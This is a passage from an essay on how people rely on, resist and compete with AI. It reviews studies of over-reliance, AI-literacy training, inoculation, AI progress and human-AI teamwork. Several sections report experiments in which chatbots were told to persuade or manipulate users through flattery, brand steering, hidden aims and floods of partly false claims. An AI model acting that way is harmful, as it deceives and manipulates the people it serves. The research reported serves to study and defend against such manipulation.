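Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". If a system is more accurate than the person using it, deferring to it may be the best policy. People in their experiments also had no particular reason to suspect someone had rigged the chatbot, and may have known from experience that ChatGPT is good at short puzzles.

A study that used an unrigged chatbot shows how hard it can be to do better than simply accepting its answers. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants averaged 13.0 correct answers, compared with 9.5 in an earlier study of people without AI, but ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. Someone who copied every answer would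 probably have done slightly better than the average participant, who sometimes overruled ChatGPT.

Counting only the wrong answers people accept is therefore a poor measure of how well they use AI. Nave, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), describes the goal as helping people benefit when AI is correct without losing out when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, which *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) defines as relying on the AI when it is right and on oneself when it isn't. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

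Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Four people use it, each of whom would get half of the questions right alone. Whenever they reject the AI's answer, they work out their own and are right half the time:

| Person | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
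| Selective | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 82 |
| Suspicious | 40 | 40 | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

The suspicious person catches 16 of the AI's 20 mistakes, more than anyone except the person who rejects everything, but also rejects 40 right answers and finishes 12 points behind the person who never checks anything. A test that used only wrong answers would still give the suspicious person a high score.

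The selective person does best, but only by two points. They reject 20 of the AI's answers, 8 of which are right, and get 10 of those 20 questions right alone. Overruling an AI helps only on questions where the person is more likely to be right than the AI is, and these become rarer as AI improves. If the AI got only 40 of the 100 questions right, a person who ignored it would instead outscore one who accepted everything, by 50 to 40.

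The final score also weights every mistake equally. A person may sensibly reject many right answers to avoid one wrong dose of medicine, especially if checking is easy.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Fernandes and colleagues found that people who reported more technical understanding of AI were slightly worse at judging how well they had done with it. On average, people thought they had solved 16.5 of the 20 problems when they had solved 13.0. The correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21, and it was 0.20 when the researchers repeated the study and promised to pay for accurate estimates. In the first study, a person one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would overestimate their score by less than one question more than a person with average understanding.

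The people who said they understood AI better didn't solve more problems either. But Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a questionnaire, and people who overrate their logic may well overrate their knowledge of AI too. The correlation could come from general overconfidence, so it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people's judgement worse.

AI may not have caused the overestimation. In the second study, people who worked without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 questions, compared with 3.8 for people who used it. ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates by similar amounts.

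### Training people to check AI's answers

A more direct approach is to teach people how chatbots fail and then test how they respond to right and wrong answers. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tried this with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Some spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The others read only a general introduction. Everyone then worked on eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

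The students who read the longer text accepted 49 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 56 per cent in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37 per cent of the right answers, while the control group rejected 19 per cent. Overall, the control group made the right choice about 63 per cent of the time and the trained group about 57 per cent. The warning seems to have made students more like the suspicious person in the example.

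The trial had too few students to rule out a useful reduction in over-reliance. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier studies in which short texts did reduce over-reliance, including one where a five-minute text reduced under-reliance as well. Those studies used simulated AI systems, and people may react differently to ChatGPT.

Longer, more practical training had better results in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils discussed faulty chatbot answers, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the reply and trying again. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out important information, which made a vague or incomplete answer likely.

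Pupils who had attended the workshop used 52 per cent of the poor prompts unchanged, compared with 67 per cent in the control group. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent in the control group. They used nearly as many of the good prompts as the control group, so there was little sign that they had become suspicious of everything. Their final answers were modestly better.

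The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. The analysis left out 27 pupils who attended but missed the test, and 19 who didn't finish all the problems. Only 40 of the remaining 116 pupils were in the control group. The pupils learned to notice when an answer was incomplete, which is easier than noticing that a complete and confident answer is false. Clerc and colleagues didn't teach them to check facts against other sources.

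Still, the workshop gave pupils practice at judging real replies, which the Estonian students didn't get from their text. Payment and feedback may have worked in Shaw and Nave's experiment for a similar reason, since people repeatedly found out when they had been wrong to trust the chatbot. A course could combine practice with feedback by having people judge a mixture of right and wrong answers and telling them the truth after each one. To find out whether general brain training has a comparable effect, researchers could randomly assign people to that course or to the same number of hours of n-back. They would then need to test both groups a few months later on subjects the course hadn't covered, and count the right answers participants rejected as well as the wrong ones they accepted.

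## Can people be trained to resist persuasion by AI?

People are harder to persuade if they have just read a warning that a chatbot may be trying to change their mind. Nobody knows whether training can protect them for longer, because researchers have run only a few trials that prepared people to resist a chatbot, and they measured the results straight away.

A persuasive chatbot is a different problem from a mistaken one. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot gave a wrong answer, which people could accept or reject. A chatbot instructed to change someone's mind will answer their objections and produce new evidence for as long as they continue the conversation.

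### How persuasive is AI?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion. These involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the model to persuade the person of a particular position. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

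A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people nearly 12 points towards the position it argued for. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. About 40 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

The researchers also tried eight persuasion strategies. The most persuasive was giving plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than using no strategy.

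Training a model to persuade also worked. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and sent only that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Personalisation, which many people fear, added only 0.4 points on average when the model was given information such as the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion.

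The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But falsehoods don't seem to explain the added persuasiveness. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

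#### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with expert persuaders. The experts included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. After AI beat them, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what AI would have written in their place.

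| Persuader | Average change in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

AI's lead over the debaters seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited the speed and length of its replies.

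People were very bad at noticing when those claims were false. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

These are large effects for a conversation of about 14 minutes, but when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They also paid participants, and a campaign's chatbot may struggle to hold unpaid people's attention for 14 minutes. Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 American election, a six-minute chat shifted support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris by nearly four points, according to PsyPost.

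### Do knowledge and intelligence protect people?

Research on persuasion gives little support to the idea that broad mental abilities protect people against influence by AI, though the evidence is thin. The case for general brain training depends on that idea.

In the comparison with human experts, AI's lead in persuasion was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). But these figures don't show how much AI changed each group's views, so the better-informed people may not have been any harder to persuade.

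Other measures of knowledge and experience made no clear difference. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked 274 Americans for money or recommended a hotel, and education didn't predict who gave in. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), how far a model could persuade people didn't vary significantly with their interest in politics, how widely they followed the news, or their familiarity with language models. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, expertise in the subject didn't help people resist the AI assistants, although enjoying effortful thinking did.

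Noticing manipulation may not be enough either. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily 150 people were fooled by misinformation. Those who were harder to fool reported slightly more of a chatbot's manipulative messages but followed its recommendations about as often as everyone else.

These results leave open whether reasoning ability helps. Unlike a trick question, a question about immigration or housing policy often has no right answer that people can work out for themselves, and someone who reasons correctly from an invented statistic can still reach a false conclusion. People who take evidence seriously might even be easier to persuade with a long list of plausible facts.

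### When people should let AI persuade them

Resisting all persuasion would be a mistake, because AI can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, cited in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello has since found that language models can also persuade people to believe such theories. A useful defence would help people resist false claims from AI while staying open to accurate corrections.

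DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, show that a badly aimed defence can also make people resist views that experts support. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view. Before this, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians.

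Of the people who saw the strongest warning, 22 per cent completely reversed their view, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw no warning. Their average change in opinion was also 28 per cent smaller, and they wrote more and argued harder with the chatbot. This left them further from what most experts believe, although a teacher reading the transcripts might have taken it for critical thinking.

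### How inoculation works

The best-studied training against manipulation is inoculation, which exposes people to weakened examples of a persuasion technique so that they resist it later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes its two main parts as a warning and a refutation that people receive before they meet the real thing. Many versions add practice. Suppose the aim is to prepare someone for a chatbot that sells investments:

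1. **Warning.** The person learns that some chatbots earn a commission and will try to rush them. This gives them a reason to be on guard.
2. **Weakened example.** They read a crude sales pitch: "Either you buy this fund today or you retire in poverty."
3. **Refutation.** The trainer explains that this is a false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. The person could choose another fund, or wait a week.
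4. **Practice.** They look for false dichotomies in new messages, or write some themselves.

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* describes the online game *Bad News*, in which players take the role of someone who spreads misinformation and learn six common strategies by using them.

McGuire's method prepared people for arguments against something they already believed. Teaching general techniques is more ambitious, because it has to protect people against messages the training never mentioned. There is some evidence that it can. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which proposes using inoculation to prepare people for AI, cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains in which resistance extended to arguments the training hadn't covered. This is a kind of transfer, though a much more limited one than from n-back to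 intelligence.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five short videos about manipulation techniques: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. They ran six randomised experiments with 6,464 people and a field study on YouTube with 22,632. The videos made people better at recognising the techniques, telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content, and deciding what to share.

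The YouTube study is valuable because its videos ran as adverts during ordinary viewing, so the people who saw them hadn't signed up to learn about manipulation. One of the researchers worked for Jigsaw, part of Google, which owns YouTube.

### Does the protection fade because people forget?

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how long inoculation lasts, using five experiments with 11,759 people. Texts and videos could still have an effect after a month, while the effect of a game faded sooner.

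Protection might fade because people stop feeling threatened and so stop bothering to defend themselves, or because they forget what they learned. Maertens and colleagues found evidence mainly for forgetting, and booster sessions that refreshed people's memory of the lesson helped prolong the protection.

Of all the research on resisting manipulation, this is the most directly connected to memory. But it matters how well people remember a particular lesson, not how many digits they can repeat or how well they do at n-back. A sensible way to use the finding would be to watch the videos, then try to name the five techniques from memory a week later and again after a month. People could also store the list in a memory palace. Nobody has shown that memorizing the list would help a person notice a false dichotomy when they aren't looking for one.

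### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Like the text that Estonian students read about ChatGPT, training against misinformation may make people suspicious of everything, and that may be the only reason they reject more false stories.

Suppose a person judges ten true headlines and ten false ones before and after training:

| | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected | Correct judgements out of 20 |
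|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| After, if only more suspicious | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| After, if better at telling them apart | 8 | 3 | 15 |

The two outcomes differ only on true headlines, so trials need to include some that are about as hard to judge as the false ones.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed earlier trials of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, with a method that measures people's ability to tell true news from false separately from their tendency to call news false. When the true and false items were comparable, the games didn't improve players' ability to tell them apart, and players became more likely to call any item false, including the true ones.

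One reply from supporters of inoculation is to improve the games. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that people became more discerning when the games included exercises with feedback. Two of them, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, had designed *Bad News*, so they took the criticism seriously enough to change the training.

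The other reply is that the criticism doesn't apply to inoculation in general. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, which found that inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything. This is better evidence than any single trial, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the games in their original form.

Learning to recognise a manipulative technique also doesn't necessarily help people recognise falsehoods. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies in which people learned to identify emotional manipulation but got no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to consider accuracy. This makes sense, because a charity can use emotional language to describe a real famine, and someone can make a false claim calmly.

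People may also fail to use what they have learned when nobody is testing them. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) notes that most trials ask people directly whether a message uses a manipulation technique. When inoculated people were shown a social media feed instead, the training had only limited effects.

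### Preparing people for chatbots

Fan and colleagues ran one of the few trials of training people to resist persuasion by chatbots. One group spent about 15 minutes on a game in which they acted as a language model being trained. They chose which word should come next, imitated sample answers and picked the better of two replies. They also saw examples of manipulation and produced persuasive messages about losing weight. The control group watched a video about the history of AI.

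Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no particular cause, or steered them towards a hotel. The odds of giving in were 42 per cent lower among people who had played the game. If 40 in 100 people would have given in without playing, about 28 would have given in after playing.

The benefit could be very small, very large or anything in between, because the plausible range runs from 4 to 65 per cent lower odds. People also knew they wouldn't lose real money. The trained group gave in less often to both the charity and the apparent scam, so Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may have created general resistance. The game raised people's self-rated understanding of AI, but this didn't explain why they resisted more.

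Poonsiriwong and colleagues came closer to testing inoculation in an ordinary conversation. Participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand, pretended to have human experiences, slipped in topics they hadn't asked about or gave harmful advice. Some had learned about these five tactics beforehand. Others were not briefed, but a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and showed a warning when it detected one.

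The control group followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 72 per cent of the time. Learning about the tactics beforehand didn't significantly reduce this, but the dog's warnings cut it to 54 per cent. When people had to type a reply to each warning before continuing, they followed the recommendations 63 per cent of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the control group.

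With only 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the briefing. Still, four in five participants reported no manipulative messages. They were especially poor at spotting flattery. They reported it only 4 per cent of the time and followed 77 per cent of the recommendations that came with it. The barking dog is an aid rather than training, so its protection presumably ends when someone switches it off.

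#### Simple warnings

Larger experiments have tested the first step of inoculation on its own. Orchinik and Rand showed some of their 3,208 participants a paragraph explaining that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade, and that a model may present only one side of an issue. All participants then discussed politics with a model that tried to change their minds. Telling people which side the model would take gave no significant extra protection.

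Orchinik and Rand report that the warnings, each a paragraph long, reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent. However, people without a warning moved by about 8 points out of 100, and the warnings reduced this by about 2 points on average, which suggests a reduction nearer to a quarter. The two calculations weight the two experiments differently, so the true benefit is probably between a quarter and a half.

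The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall, which is encouraging. But Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether people who had read a warning would still accept an accurate correction, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's results are a reason to test that.

The effect of a warning seems to depend on what it reveals. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell people that they are talking to AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label on British adults and also showed some of them the chatbot's instructions, which included an order to hide its aim. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the label, and 6.3 with both the label and the instructions.

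Almost everyone already knew they were talking to AI, so the label added no new information. Learning the chatbot's purpose made them argue back more. But this works only if whoever runs the chatbot is honest about its purpose, which a scammer won't be. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may stop paying attention to such notices after seeing many of them.

#### Why a conversation may be harder to resist than a headline

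Most of the evidence for inoculation comes from studies of headlines, posts and other messages that don't change in response to the reader. A chatbot can answer objections and mix manipulation with useful help, so people can't simply dismiss everything it writes.

Inoculation may also teach people to look for the wrong things. The videos cover scapegoating, emotional language and other recognisable tricks, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuades best by supplying large numbers of facts, some of them false. Someone who has learned to spot a false dichotomy might not suspect a polite, well-organised list of statistics. A short warning that the list may be one-sided probably prepares people better for this kind of persuasion, which could explain why such warnings work.

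Personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive in these experiments, so the fear that AI will exploit personal information has less support so far. But the model was given only a few details about a stranger, so the experiments don't show how persuasive a chatbot could be after a year of conversations with someone who had come to rely on it.

Another possible defence is to limit the speed and volume of AI's arguments. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to short messages at human speed, its persuasive effect fell by about 4 points. A person could try something similar by asking for one argument at a time and checking its main claim before reading the next. Nobody has tested whether people who do this are harder to mislead.

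## Could a trained person keep up with AI?

No training will let a person overtake AI at a task where it is already well ahead and still improving. But a person can be competitive without beating AI. They may still be needed if they can add something useful when working with it or check what it produces.

### The limits of human speed

The psychologist Nelson Cowan concluded in a 2001 review that most adults can hold about four items in mind at once if they can't rehearse or group them. Even after all his practice with digits, Steve Faloon could hold only about that many groups. A language model can draw on hundreds of thousands of words while it writes an answer, though it doesn't use all of them equally well.

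People are also slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that deliberate human behaviour runs at roughly 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character of English carries only about one bit because the preceding letters make it fairly easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

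Zheng and Meister also looked at memory competitions. Specifying the order of a shuffled deck of cards takes about 226 bits. The record they used for memorising a deck was 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. A beginner who needs five minutes memorises less than one bit a second. Training can therefore make someone more than 20 times faster at this task, but the champion's bit rate is still less than twice the typist's.

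Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out the mostly unconscious work of controlling the body, such as staying upright on rough ground. The estimate also doesn't measure how good a person's choices are, because bits count only the options they chose between. A mathematician who picks one of four approaches to a proof has produced two bits, but a good pick could save a year of work. So people may still be able to make better decisions, even though the limit rules out racing AI at reading or writing.

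### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their abilities by the length of the tasks they can do. It introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR sets the length of each task, mostly in software, by timing skilled professionals on it, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve of how an AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. In early 2025 the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes.

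*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can do is doubling every 3.6 months.

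A horizon of a week refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also compares the people in its tests to new hires, so someone who already knows the project might need much less than a week.

The rate of improvement is better established than the length of the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. A systematic error in those times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

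METR has also investigated whether AI is speeding up its own development. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

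OpenAI's figures show a similar trend. The company measured the error 13 of its models made when predicting text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Nobody knows how much practical ability a given drop in error brings, so this doesn't mean the models are seven times better.

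Better AI helps build the next AI, so one advance can lead to another. Mental training has shown no sign of compounding in this way, since even longer training hasn't reliably brought larger gains.

A result in mathematics gives some idea of how far AI has come. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mathematicians with exceptional ability and a lifetime of practice had been trying to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years.

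### Why a one-time gain can't keep pace

A one-time gain can only delay people falling behind AI, because AI keeps improving. A program that made people 20 per cent faster at everything for the rest of their lives would do far more than any trial has found, but AI's time horizon grows by 20 per cent in about four weeks at its present rate. Even doubling people's speed would delay them falling behind by only 3.6 months.

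The gains in real trials are much smaller, and researchers measure them in standard deviations, which compare people with other people. A gain of 0.12 standard deviations can't be converted into hours of work, so it doesn't show how much longer a task someone could now do or how much closer they are to a machine.

AI's progress is hard to put on any scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because an extra point may reflect a large improvement at one level and almost none at another. Time horizons have the same problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

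The type of task matters too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. For an 80 per cent chance of success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

Without a common scale, we can't say how many times faster AI is improving than a trained person, but the argument against catching up doesn't depend on that number. If AI is already better than the best people at a task, a small improvement won't help anyone beat it. If AI is worse but still improving, training delays the point at which it overtakes people. A one-time gain could give someone a lasting lead only where AI stops improving before it reaches human level.

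### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go is the best case for studying what happens when experts train hard after a machine has beaten them. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Professionals began to study AI's moves, and soon had free programs at least as strong as AlphaGo on their own computers.

Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after AI surpassed them, according to *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). Shin, Kim and colleagues used a superhuman program to compare 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves AI would have chosen. After AI surpassed them, players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good.

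Choi, Kang and colleagues, in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2025), found that players improved most in the early part of the game. One likely reason is that every game starts from an empty board, so players can memorise AI's openings. Later positions are nearly always new, so players have to rely on their own understanding.

The machines improved much faster. In 2017 DeepMind reported that a new version, AlphaGo Zero, had won 100 games to none against the version that defeated Lee. AlphaGo Zero had learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games.

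The professionals' work was still worthwhile because improvement makes a big difference against other people, even if it makes almost no difference against a much stronger machine. Under Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another, a player who gains 100 points can expect to score 64 per cent against a former equal. Against a machine rated 1,000 points higher, the same gain raises the expected result from about 3 wins in 1,000 games to about 6.

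People have occasionally beaten superhuman Go programs since then. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against one by slowly encircling a large group of its stones, a threat that most human players would have noticed. But he wasn't the better player in general. He exploited a weakness that researchers had found by training another program to look for it (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

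### Adding something when working with AI

Even if people can't beat AI, people and AI together may do better than AI alone. The early evidence was discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

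The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. Adding a person to an AI that was already better made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54, presumably because people overruled the AI too often when it was right.

Most of those experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's, but the same pattern has appeared with chatbots. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those with only their usual resources scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't use it.

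Programmers' gains from AI seem to be growing. METR found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI. In a February update, METR (2026) thought developers were probably faster with AI than a year before, but it could no longer measure this well because many refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers by the middle of the year, assuming the code was as good as before.

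Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, suggests a figure nearer ten. Progress at Anthropic also depends on computing power, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster, so AI would have to make researchers far more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. These estimates are very uncertain, but they describe people who still make a valuable contribution to work that AI mostly does.

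#### Comparative advantage

In most of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the person and the AI worked on the same question. In an office they can divide the work, and then a person can be useful even if AI is better at everything. Take an office that writes summaries and interviews clients:

| Output per hour | Summaries | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| AI, if it does only this | 20 | 4 |
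| Person, if they do only this | 1 | 2 |

The office has ten hours of each worker's time. It needs 20 interviews and as many summaries as possible:

| Who does the interviews | AI's summaries | Person's summaries | Total summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (5 hours) | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Person (10 hours) | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The AI gives up five summaries to do each interview, but the person gives up only half of one. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in interviews because the person gives up fewer summaries to do each one, even though the AI is twice as fast.

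The example works only because AI's time is limited. If the office could rent more AI for £2 an hour, it could get all 20 interviews in five hours for £10. The person's ten hours would then be worth £10 to the office, or £1 an hour. Comparative advantage ensures that people can always add something, but not that they will be paid enough to live on.

#### Where people are still better

People are in a stronger position where AI can't yet do the work well enough. The research group Epoch AI has been testing this on its own jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects, holding AI to the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models scored 65 per cent on average.

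*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met the staff standard on any task. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 per cent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can train AI on mathematics and code by checking the answers automatically, but a choice of research direction is much harder to check that way.

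While such gaps last, they make some human skills more valuable. For example, AI might learn to do nine hours of a ten-hour job almost instantly. Before AI, a person who became 10 per cent quicker at the remaining hour saved six minutes, or 1 per cent of the job. With AI, the job takes an hour, so the same six minutes are 10 per cent of it.

This is probably the best argument for training to stay competitive. But it supports practising the parts of the job that AI does badly, such as picking out the key findings, and those parts keep changing. The best score in Epoch's tests rose by 17 points in a month. If the two rounds were equally hard, a skill that takes a year to learn could lose much of its advantage before the year is over.

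### Checking what AI produces

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The first version of the Riemann hypothesis proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need 590 days to read it. But *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that Lean's community certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

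The computer confirmed that every step followed from the ones before. People have to confirm that the theorem at the end is the Riemann hypothesis and that the definitions behind it mean what mathematicians think they mean. They need to know the subject well to do that, but they don't need to be able to find the proof or hold much of it in mind.

Few jobs have anything like Lean. No program can certify an AI's plan for reorganising a hospital, so people have to check it themselves, which takes time. Checking 100 AI answers a day at five minutes each would take someone more than eight hours. If mental training made them 10 per cent quicker, they would still need seven and a half hours. In practice they will check only a few, so choosing the right ones matters more than checking faster.

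A trained person also needs independent evidence. Two unrelated sources that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time will both be wrong on only about 1 question in 100. If the second source copied from the first, both will be wrong on about 10 in 100. Asking the same chatbot again, or checking a website that chatbots wrote, may therefore add very little, however carefully the person compares the answers.

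#### Institutions or individuals?

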